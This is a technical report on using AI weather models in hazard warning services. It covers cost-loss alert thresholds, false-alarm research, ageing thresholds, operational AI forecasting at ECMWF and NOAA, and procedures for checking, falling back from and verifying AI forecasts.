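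Building physics into an AI model can also lead it to overestimate rainfall. Das, Posch and colleagues (2024) tested NowcastNet, which has physical equations for moving rain built into its network, in *Hybrid physics-AI outperforms numerical weather prediction for extreme precipitation nowcasting*. It forecast heavy rain better than the leading American short-range physics-based model, but at longer lead times it overestimated the total over larger areas. River forecasters depend on that total, so a correction that improves local rainfall forecasts could still cause false flood alarms downstream.

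## Setting an alert threshold: missed events and false alarms

Even with a well-corrected forecast, a service has to decide how likely a disaster must be before it alerts people. Lowering the threshold reduces missed events but increases false alarms. The best choice depends on what acting costs and what it saves, so two users may need different thresholds for the same forecast, and sometimes different weather models.

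### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a city can open cooling centres at a cost $C$, and that this would prevent a loss $L$ if dangerous heat arrives. Opening them costs $C$ whatever the weather does. Leaving them closed costs $pL$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of dangerous heat. The city should therefore act when

$$pL>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

The fraction $C/L$ is the cost-loss ratio. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. $L$ includes only the loss that acting would prevent. If the heat does 50 units of harm and cooling centres can prevent 20 of them, $L$ is 20. *GenCast* (2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's ensemble, traces the cost-loss model of decisions to work from 1952 and 1977.

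The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the true chance of dangerous heat is 6% on each of 100 days, but the system shows 4%. The city never opens its cooling centres, and about six days of dangerous heat cost it 120 units. Opening them on all 100 days would have cost 100. A system that always shows two-thirds of the true probability would not trigger an alert when the true chance is between 5% and 7.5%, although it should. Judging by its occurrence ratio, raw IFS-ENS had an error of about that size for new heat records in 2022.

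The service can recalibrate the forecasts or lower its displayed threshold, in this case to 3.3%, if it has enough past events to measure the error. Nath and colleagues argue that African weather centres should use local observations to correct AI rainfall forecasts before judging how useful they are.

Published figures on the value of forecasts may not reveal that a model understates risk. *GenCast* reports the value a system could achieve with optimally recalibrated probabilities, so such a model can still score well.

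### What a forecast is worth to different users

The usual measure is relative economic value:

$$V=\frac{E_{\text{climate}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climate}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Each $E$ is a user's average expense. $E_{\text{climate}}$ is the expense of a user who knows only how often the event happens and so either always acts or never acts, whichever is cheaper. A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast no better than that fixed choice has a value of 0.

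Single forecasts are of little use to people whose protection costs little compared with the loss it prevents. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) calculated the value of one-day AI forecasts of unusual warmth, meaning temperatures above the local 90th percentile. The single forecast had value only for cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, whereas the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. The city with a 5% threshold falls just below the single forecast's range. Because such warmth occurs on about one day in ten, the city would do better to act every day than to rely on a yes-or-no forecast that misses some events.

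Converting single forecasts into probabilities can narrow the gap with ensemble forecasts. Nath and colleagues found that, after such a conversion, GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Africa were about as skilful overall as those from the ensemble model FGN, though FGN was significantly better at longer lead times.

*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that models struggled to provide value for rain and wind at cost-loss ratios below 0.01. One likely reason is that a raw 50-member ensemble cannot give a probability between zero and 2%.

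### Why most alerts for rare events are false

Suppose dangerous heat occurs on 10 days in 1,000. A system catches 80% of those days and raises an alert on 5% of the other 990. It produces 8 hits and about 50 false alarms, so 86% of its alerts are false. The table shows how the same system performs as the event becomes rarer, with a cost of 1 and a loss of 20.

| Events per 1,000 days | Hits | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false | Expense if the city never acts | Expense with alerts |
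|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% | 2,000 | 525 |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 86% | 200 | 97.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 98% | 20 | 54.8 |

In the middle row, the system halves the city's expense even though six out of seven alerts are false. In the last row, the city would be better off without it. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the condition for alerts to be cheaper than never acting:

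$$\frac{H}{F}>\frac{C}{L-C}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}$$

$H$ is the share of events caught, $F$ is the share of quiet days with an alert, and $s$ is how often the event happens. Here the system catches 80% of events and raises alerts on 5% of quiet days, so $H/F$ is 16. The right side is 5.2 for an event that occurs on 10 days in 1,000 and 52.6 for one that occurs on 1 day in 1,000, so the system is worth using only for the more common event. To be worth using for the rarer one, it would have to raise alerts on no more than about 1.5% of quiet days while still catching 80% of events.

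That standard is hard to meet because systems usually miss a larger share of events as the events become more extreme. Stephenson shows that a service minimising its average expense would eventually have to issue far fewer warnings than there are events. But average expense may be the wrong target, since a city can absorb many small costs more easily than one catastrophe.

He therefore also looked at how to limit the worst losses. In his example, the event occurs once a month on average and the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. Average expense is lowest with a threshold that raises false alarms on 8% of quiet days and catches just under half of the events. Keeping the total low in an exceptionally bad month requires a threshold that raises false alarms on 23% of quiet days and catches about three-quarters of the events. The calculation treats days as independent, but heatwaves last for several days.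 This generally makes total losses more variable, which strengthens the case for accepting extra false alarms.

### When HRES is worth more than AIFS

The better of two models can differ between users because the models make different kinds of errors. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) compared five-day AIFS and HRES forecasts from March 2024 to March 2025 in *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts*. In some southern European cities, HRES was worth more to users whose protection was cheap relative to the possible loss, and AIFS to those whose protection was expensive.

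HRES had higher sensitivity, so it caught more of the extremes, while AIFS had higher specificity, so it raised fewer false alarms on days without extremes. The more sensitive model is the better choice when protection is cheap, because a false alarm then costs little and a miss costs a lot. When protection is expensive, the more specific model is better.

The counts of 2022 heat records by Biegert and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Per 100 records, HRES's 53 hits and 99 false alarms and Aurora's 27 and 11 lead to these expenses:

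| Cost and loss | HRES | Aurora | Never acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1, loss 20 | 1,092 | 1,498 | 2,000 |
| Cost 1, loss 2 | 246 | 184 | 200 |

Relying on HRES costs less than relying on Aurora at cost-loss ratios below about 0.23, and more at higher ratios. At a ratio of 0.5, HRES is worse than having no forecast at all. These figures apply to forecasts used as issued. A service could make an AI model more sensitive by issuing alerts when it forecasts 38 °C instead of 40 °C, but this would also cause more false alarms.

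The study by Olivetti and colleagues covered six southern European and six Asian cities, according to Devdiscourse's *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*. AIFS temperature forecasts were often worth more in Bangkok and Mumbai, while HRES did better in Rome and Athens. The researchers also tested the assumption that each consecutive error costs more than the last, because damage accumulates and people lose trust. Under that assumption, the forecasts' value often fell sharply, and wind forecasts sometimes lost all their value.

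The study covered one year in 12 cities, too small a sample to contain many unprecedented events, and using ERA5 as the reference may have biased the results toward AIFS. It also compared single forecasts rather than ensembles. An ensemble lets each user choose an alert threshold, so the same forecast can serve cities where protection is cheap and cities where it is expensive.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

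Under the cost-loss rule, a false alarm costs only as much as one unnecessary action. If false alarms also make people less likely to respond next time, the threshold should be higher. Most field research on this effect concerns tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They compared people's responses with their county's false-alarm ratio, the share of its tornado warnings over three years that had proved false. They estimated that a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

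Trainor and colleagues' own data raise some doubt about whether false alarms discourage people from acting. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area, and how often people thought they happened did not predict whether they acted. It is unclear how false alarms could discourage people who don't notice them. With only 17 counties, some other difference between places could be responsible. The response rate was 11%, and the researchers urge considerable caution.

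A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states. The county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to follow future warnings, and 38% that they would second-guess them. However, the surveys relied on people's reports of past behaviour and guesses about future behaviour. The average county false-alarm ratio was already 87–88%, so the study is weak evidence about what happens when a service with few false alarms starts to issue many.

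Casualty records avoid the problem of self-reporting. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornado casualties since 1986 with local false-alarm ratios. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the pair as finding "strong" evidence that a higher recent local ratio increases deaths and injuries. Trainor and colleagues report the increase in that study as 29–40%. This is the most serious evidence for a false-alarm effect because it concerns actual harm, but it cannot establish that people died because they ignored a warning.

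Earlier studies of floods and hurricanes, which Trainor and colleagues summarise, mostly found that false alarms had no effect. Those hazards may be more relevant to AI forecasts than tornadoes are, because AI forecasts give days of notice and tornado warnings give only minutes. Mackie (2023) writes in a briefing note that a single false alarm usually does no harm if people understand why it happened, but repeated ones can. This distinction could reconcile some of the results.

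How much this should change a threshold depends on the assumed loss of trust. If each false alarm does damage worth $T$ to future responses, the rule becomes

$$p>\frac{C+T}{L+T}$$

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, a $T$ of 1 raises the threshold from 5% to 9.5%. Missed events can also damage trust, which increases $L$ and lowers the threshold.

In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assumed that the share of people who comply with warnings equals the threshold, so that 30% comply if the service warns at 30%. When protection is cheap, the best threshold is then $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather warning service used at the time. They also assumed that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. But the forecast probability of a record-breaking event may never reach 58% several days ahead, in which case a service with that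 threshold would issue no warning.

The field evidence does not support such a large loss of compliance. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* also finds that false alarms increase flood damage, but it uses a simulation that assumes they reduce trust. A service would do better to explain each false alarm publicly and measure how people respond than to raise its threshold tenfold because of an assumed loss of compliance.

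### Why fixed thresholds age

Suppose a city's daily summer maxima follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, and its warning service issues alerts for days above 40 °C. About 6 summer days in 1,000 exceed that threshold. If the climate warms by 1 °C, the number rises to 12, and with 2 °C of warming it rises to 23. The service would then issue nearly four times as many alerts even though no one had changed the threshold.

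Issuing more alerts is right if 40 °C is still as dangerous as before. If residents have since installed air conditioning, cooling centres prevent less harm and the threshold may need to rise. An ageing population would be a reason to lower it.

Tying the threshold to recent climate creates a different problem. If the service always alerts for the hottest 1% of days in the past 30 years, the number of alerts stays roughly stable while the heat that triggers them becomes more dangerous. An alert for record heat is worse, because each new record raises the threshold, so a second heatwave just as deadly as the first would not trigger it. River services have the same problem with return-period flows estimated from old records.

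A probability threshold such as 5% stays valid longer because it depends on costs and losses, not on how often the event occurs. But the forecast probabilities can still become inaccurate if the service calibrated them on cooler years. Stephenson considers it reasonable to treat an event's frequency as constant only over short periods, such as a season. Messori and colleagues note that many types of extreme are also becoming more severe, which can increase the loss from a missed event.

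Warming makes one part of the problem easier, because a smaller share of alerts is false when dangerous days are more common. If dangerous days in the earlier example doubled from 10 to 20 per 1,000, the same system's share of false alerts would fall from 86% to 75%.

### Graded alerts, early action and impact-based warnings

A service with several possible actions doesn't need a single threshold. Each action has its own cost-loss ratio, as in this hypothetical plan for a riverside town:

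| Action | Cost | Extra loss avoided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put staff on standby and clear drains | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Move vehicles and equipment | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Close riverside roads | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| Evacuate homes | 120 | 200 | 60% |

The third column shows only what each step saves beyond the earlier ones. If the flood probability is 4% six days ahead and 15% three days ahead, the town clears its drains after the first forecast and moves its vehicles after the second. If the probability then falls and no flood comes, the false alarm has cost 6 units instead of the 141 for the whole plan. Colour-coded alerts similarly give the public less drastic steps to take at the lower levels.

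AI forecasts suit early action, which can be based on a modest probability several days ahead. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) applied AI weather forecasts to deciding when a power company should send out repair crews. The forecasts' peak economic value was only 20% lower five days ahead (0.302) than one day ahead (0.377). Under the central assumptions, sending crews early paid if it cost less than $1,546 per county per day. Assuming a higher value for lost electricity and faster repairs raised that limit to $15,457. Uncertainty about the loss can therefore shift a threshold as much as a poor forecast can.

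Some actions have to start before the forecast probability is high. If an evacuation takes 24 hours and the forecast reaches 60% only 12 hours before the event, the town has to accept a lower threshold or prepare in advance to evacuate faster.

Impact-based warnings base the alert level on expected damage, not on the weather alone. For example, 60 mm of rain may be harmless on dry fields but flood an underpass in a city, so the two places need different rainfall thresholds. A warning service can also consider both likelihood and severity. A 10% chance of a flood that would cause 60 units of damage has the same expected loss as a 60% chance of one that would cause 10 units, and may deserve the same alert level.

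Basing warnings on expected damage makes them more useful but requires a more accurate forecast, because damage often rises much faster than the hazard. A river model that underestimates flood peaks could therefore put an exceptional flood in too low a damage category. For a flood beyond any on record, a town also has no past damage to base its estimate on. It would have to map in advance which homes, roads and substations would be under water at each river level, including levels the river has never reached.

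## Running an AI warning service in daily operation

By late 2026, ECMWF and the US National Weather Service were running AI weather models every day alongside their physics-based models, and human forecasters still decided whether to issue a warning. Almost no public evidence shows whether AI guidance has made those warnings better or worse, so a service that adopts an AI model needs its own checks, fallback rules and records.

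### Which services run AI models

| Service | AI models | Role beside physics-based models |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS Single since February 2025, AIFS ensemble since July 2025 | Run side by side |
| United States | AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS since December 2025 | Two run side by side; HGEFS blends both kinds |
| United Kingdom | FastNet, still in development | Physics-based models remain in charge; a blend is the likely next step |

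According to ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026), the centre aims "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine its strengths with those of AI. AIFS cannot run alone because it starts from the physics-based analysis. In a mid-2026 presentation, ECMWF (2026) described AI systems that don't use that analysis as "not yet operationally proven". AIFS Single also feeds the European and global flood forecasting systems, EFAS and GloFAS, which show the river forecast based on it next to the one based on the IFS ensemble.

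NOAA, the parent agency of the US weather service, made AIGFS by training GraphCast further on a mix of American and European data (NOAA, 2025). Its AI ensemble, AIGEFS, has 31 members, and HGEFS combines them with the 31 members of the physics-based ensemble, GEFS. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), an AIGFS forecast needs 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart, and AIGEFS needs 9%. A service that already runs a physics-based model can therefore add an AI model with little extra computing. NOAA also continues to invest in physics-based forecasting. In November 2026 it launched a regional system with hourly updates for North America, according to CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026).

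The UK Met Office has been slower to adopt AI. Its AI model, FastNet, is "not yet operational", according to the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*. The office intends to change its operations only when the evidence is clear across a range of uses. Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026), who work there, argue that running AI and physics-based models side by side could bring new science into use faster and in a trusted way.

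The China Meteorological Administration introduced its own AI forecasting models in 2024, and in 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent millions of farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival. Neither step shows how much AI forecasts contribute to official severe-weather warnings in those countries.

Forecasters in the American and British services use AI forecasts as one piece of guidance. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists AI models alongside the physics-based and statistical models its forecasters consult. The Met Office expects meteorologists to keep checking model output and judging its uncertainty. ECMWF supplies forecasts to national services, which issue the warnings.

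### Warnings that AI guidance informed

Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 is the clearest success, because Google DeepMind's model helped American forecasters warn Jamaica early that the storm would strengthen rapidly. Hurricane Lowell in September 2026 was more mixed. The same model's track forecasts were accurate but kept changing, while the official forecast changed less. In both storms, forecasters helped by adjusting the AI output before passing it on.

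In the best-documented recent failure, which has no known connection with AI, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City on an evening in April 2026 for which the afternoon forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that several weather balloon launches in the region had been late or missing that morning. This could have contributed, but no one has established the cause.

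There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI forecast led a service to miss a warning, but this is weak reassurance because no public record would reliably reveal one. Since June 2026, American verification websites have shown how AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS perform against observations and analyses, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026). These websites do not count the warnings that forecasters issued, withheld or changed because of an AI forecast. ECMWF's public scorecards have the same limit, and the Dublin flood pilot has published no alert results.

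Deaths are a poor substitute for such a record, because people can die after an excellent forecast. Suppose a river floods a street at 6 a.m. and the service's threshold is 30%:

| What the records show | Where the warning failed |
|---|---|
| The evening forecast gave a 2% chance of flooding | Probably the forecast, though a true 2% chance sometimes comes up |
| The forecast gave 60%, but nobody issued an alert | The decision |
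| The service sent the alert at 10 p.m., but phones received it at 5 a.m. | Delivery |
| Residents received the alert at 10 p.m. and stayed | The response |

A better weather model could help only in the first case. People died in Jamaica despite early notice of Hurricane Melissa, and the forecast record alone is not enough to determine why.

### Missing observations

If balloons, satellites or river gauges stop reporting, the analysis gets worse, and so does every forecast that starts from it. A parallel physics-based run will not expose the problem if it uses the same analysis as the AI model. For example, both of ECMWF's models started from an analysis in which Melissa was far too weak.

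A service can compare the number of observations received from each region with the usual number for that hour. It should also check the analysis against instruments close to the hazard, and look at a forecast from another centre that makes its own analysis. If observations are missing upwind of a possible storm, the service should put less trust in a low-risk forecast until the next analysis arrives.

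### Changed input data

Better input data can make AI forecasts worse. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20% when the old AIFS started from the analysis of the upgraded IFS, introduced in May 2026.

Retraining AIFS for the new system recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that when they used only the five months of trial data from the new system in the last round of training, the model either fitted them too closely or failed to learn the new conditions. Mixing in older operational data worked better, but temperature errors in parts of the Arctic were still 30% larger than for the old model with the old analysis, probably because the IFS now represents snow on sea ice differently and the trial data included little winter. The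 increase in error was smaller when they scored the forecasts against observations.

On the day of the upgrade, ECMWF stopped running its experimental versions of four other AI models, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, according to its *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2*. A warning service that relied on one of those forecasts would have had to find a replacement or run the model independently, starting from an analysis that might not suit the model.

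A service can test its AI model by running it from both the old and the new analyses for several weeks before the switch, because ECMWF produces both versions in parallel and releases test data. The service then has to recheck everything downstream. ECMWF recalibrates its method for turning grid-cell rainfall into local rainfall with each new IFS version, and the 2026 version carries more rain inland from the sea. A coastal flood threshold tuned to the old rainfall could now give too many alerts.

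### Physically inconsistent output

An AI model can produce physically impossible values. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* gives negative rainfall as an example. Developers can prevent this by restricting each variable to its possible range, as ECMWF now does in both versions of AIFS. But variables that are each within range can still be inconsistent with one another, and ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* includes cases of rain without cloud.

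The same document describes a fault that was more dangerous because each value looked plausible. At certain fixed points, including one in the Fens in eastern England and one in southern Mongolia, AIFS Single predicted rain day after day in clear, settled weather. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm, and it seemed to be added to real rain when a storm arrived. ECMWF traced the fault to soil moisture, which had too much influence in training. Developers reduced that influence by a factor of 100, and the corrected version went into operation in July 2025.

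Comparing each grid cell's monthly total with those of its neighbours would have revealed this fault, which a check on single values would have missed. ECMWF also warns of unphysical patterns in the AIFS ensemble beyond ten days, especially under high ground, so mountain services have a reason to ignore that part of the forecast.

Filters that remove forecast errors must use physical limits, not past records. A rule that rejected any temperature more than 2 °C above the local record would remove obvious errors on most days, but it would also delete a correct forecast of an unprecedented heatwave. A person should review any forecast that exceeds the record.

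### Updates without notice

On 27 July 2026 the US weather service upgraded AIGFS. It changed the training objective, trained the model on four more years of American analyses and extended the training forecasts to 72 hours, partly to strengthen the model's weak cyclones. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) is timed at 19:20 UTC, more than seven hours after the start time of the new version's first run. A user who had been adding 30 km/h to the old version's cyclone winds would have begun to overstate them that afternoon.

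Weather services sometimes change physics-based models at short notice too. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-57* (2026) announced a repair to GEFS nearly four hours after the start time of the run it affected. In 2025, ECMWF apologised for not giving earlier notice of an emergency fix to soil moisture in the IFS, a variable that matters for floods and heat. Services usually give more notice of major upgrades. The National Weather Service asked for public comments on its next version of GFS and promised 30 days' notice.

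A warning service can detect changes to a forecast model by recording the version number of every forecast it receives. ECMWF's files contain this number, which changed from 1 to 2 when the new AIFS ensemble was introduced. Since a small repair may leave the number unchanged, the service should also track daily statistics, such as average rainfall and the strongest wind in its region. If the gap between the AI and physics-based forecasts suddenly widens, the service has reason to ask the provider what changed.

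### When AI models agree

When three AI models all forecast a quiet day, their agreement is weaker evidence of safety if they tend to miss the same dangerous events. Suppose each model misses 30% of these events. All three would miss 2.7% of them (0.3³) if their misses were independent, but 30% if they always failed together, which is no better than using one model.

Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi tended to forecast records at the same places and times. They conclude that the models err on the same events, perhaps because of biases in their shared training data. The agreement alone does not prove this, because any two skilful forecasts of the same weather will tend to agree. A better test would count how often the models missed the same observed records. Shared misses are still likely, because the models were trained on the same data and all tend to underestimate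 records.

Forecasters should group models by origin before counting how many agree. AIGFS is a retrained version of GraphCast, so agreement between the two is only weak confirmation. A physics-based forecast that starts from a separate analysis is better confirmation, although it can also be wrong.

Blending AI and physics-based forecasts can hide a useful disagreement between them. If all 31 physics-based members of HGEFS exceed 40 °C and none of the 31 AI members does, the combined probability is 50%. It is also 50% if about half of each group exceeds 40 °C. In the first case, one kind of model is badly wrong, and the forecaster needs to find out which. A service should always display the two groups separately.

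### A procedure for each forecast

Dueben and colleagues list what daily forecast production requires, including round-the-clock operation, monitoring, audit trails and fallback options. For a warning service with an AI model, this could mean the following routine:

1. Check that the observations arrived and that the model versions have not changed.
2. Run or download an AI ensemble and a physics-based ensemble, with at least one forecast from a different centre's analysis.
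3. Flag the case if either forecast, or the latest observations, approach the local record or the strongest event of that type in the training data. Also flag unusual combinations of variables and unusually large disagreements.
4. Send every flagged case to a forecaster with the authority to issue or withhold an alert, and record the reason for the decision.
5. Store the forecasts, the versions, the decision and the times at which people received the alert.

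The flags in step 3 cannot be based on the AI output alone, because a model can miss an unfamiliar event without any sign of trouble in its output, as FourCastNet did when it was trained without strong cyclones. The physics-based forecast or the observations may be the only sign that conditions are unfamiliar.

The service should agree on its fallback rules before an emergency, when there is time to argue about them:

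| Situation | What the service does |
|---|---|
| The AI forecast is late, missing or physically impossible | Uses the physics-based ensemble with its own tested thresholds |
| The physics-based forecast is late or missing | Uses the AI ensemble, but a forecaster reviews every case near a threshold |
| A new version or new input data has not passed its tests | Keeps the old version if possible, or uses the physics-based ensemble |
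| The two forecasts disagree about a dangerous event | Starts cheap precautions if either crosses its threshold; a forecaster decides on costly ones |
| Observations show danger that neither forecast contains | Lets the forecaster issue an alert immediately |

The fourth rule will increase false alarms, so the service should apply it only to steps it can readily repeat, such as clearing drains. It should also rehearse the first rule by switching the AI forecast off for a day, because a forecaster who has not interpreted a physics-based ensemble for two years is a poor fallback. Dueben and colleagues see a central risk that experts lose their skills as automated systems take over critical work, and they recommend regular hands-on practice and stress tests.

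The archive has to include quiet days, because a record of disasters alone would leave out false alarms. It also has to keep the original forecasts, because rerunning an old case with a newer model may produce a very different forecast from the one forecasters saw at the time.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has caught all ten dangerous events since it began. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the events are independent, the chance of such a record is $(1-m)^{10}$. The highest miss rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of catching all $n$ events is

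$$m=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Events, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A system that catches ten events out of ten could still miss about one in four over the long run. If it misses one of the ten, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to 39%. Ten towns in the same heatwave do not count as ten events, because one forecast error could affect them all.

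Frequent upgrades make the problem worse. AIFS Single had three versions between February 2025 and May 2026, and experience with one version does not fully transfer to the next. A region with four dangerous events a year would need almost 15 years without a miss to bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 5%, far longer than any AI model is likely to stay in service.

Rerunning the current version of a model on past disasters provides more test cases, but many of them were in its training data. The latest AIFS ensemble was trained on data up to the end of 2024, so a good forecast of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave would be weak evidence of its skill on unseen events. Only weather from 2025 onwards can properly test that skill.

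### How much testing should come first?

Dueben and colleagues describe a March 2026 *Nature* article by Nath and Palmer as part of a growing literature testing whether AI models' gains hold for extremes. The argument for stricter testing is that ordinary scores are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues want further rigorous verification before anyone relies solely on AI models for early warning, and consider it vital to fund and run physics-based models in parallel. More than 200 experts met in October 2025 to improve the evaluation of AI forecasts before operational use, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025).

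*Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) calls for checks of physical realism as well as general scores. ECMWF's latest upgrade supports this recommendation. The new AIFS Single smooths its forecasts less and has more realistic vertical air motion, but its average error is slightly worse on some measures. ECMWF still judged it more useful, whereas a service that approved models on average error alone might have rejected it.

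ECMWF found the cause of the false rain in the Fens, so Eco-Business' *The part Chinese AI could play in predicting extreme weather* goes too far in objecting that nobody can track and explain an AI forecast's errors. But ECMWF did so by studying a fault that recurred at the same places, and a single missed storm gives investigators much less to work with.

The case for moving faster is strongest in countries with poor forecasts, where every year of further testing is another year with the old warnings. An opinion article in the Miami Herald argues that AI models can give developing countries accurate forecasts without the supercomputers and large trained workforces that physics-based systems need. The article also counts satellite networks among the savings, which is less convincing because today's operational AI models still depend on those satellites, even if another country pays for them.

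A national service also usually has an alternative to an AI forecast, because global physics-based forecasts are free. It can compare the two at its own stations, and this takes far fewer events than proving that the AI system has a low miss rate. Suppose that, with equal numbers of false alarms, the AI system catches eight floods that the existing system missed, and the existing system catches one that the AI system missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the AI system would occur only about 2% of the time. These nine floods would be reasonable grounds for adopting the AI system, even though its true miss rate remained uncertain.

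NOAA launched its AI weather model, AIGFS, knowing that it forecast cyclone strength worse than the conventional GFS model did, and released an upgrade seven months later. The launch was defensible because American hurricane forecasters had better strength forecasts from other sources. A country without such forecasts could still use the AI model's track forecasts to put staff on standby and move supplies early, but it would need another source for the wind speeds in its evacuation plan.
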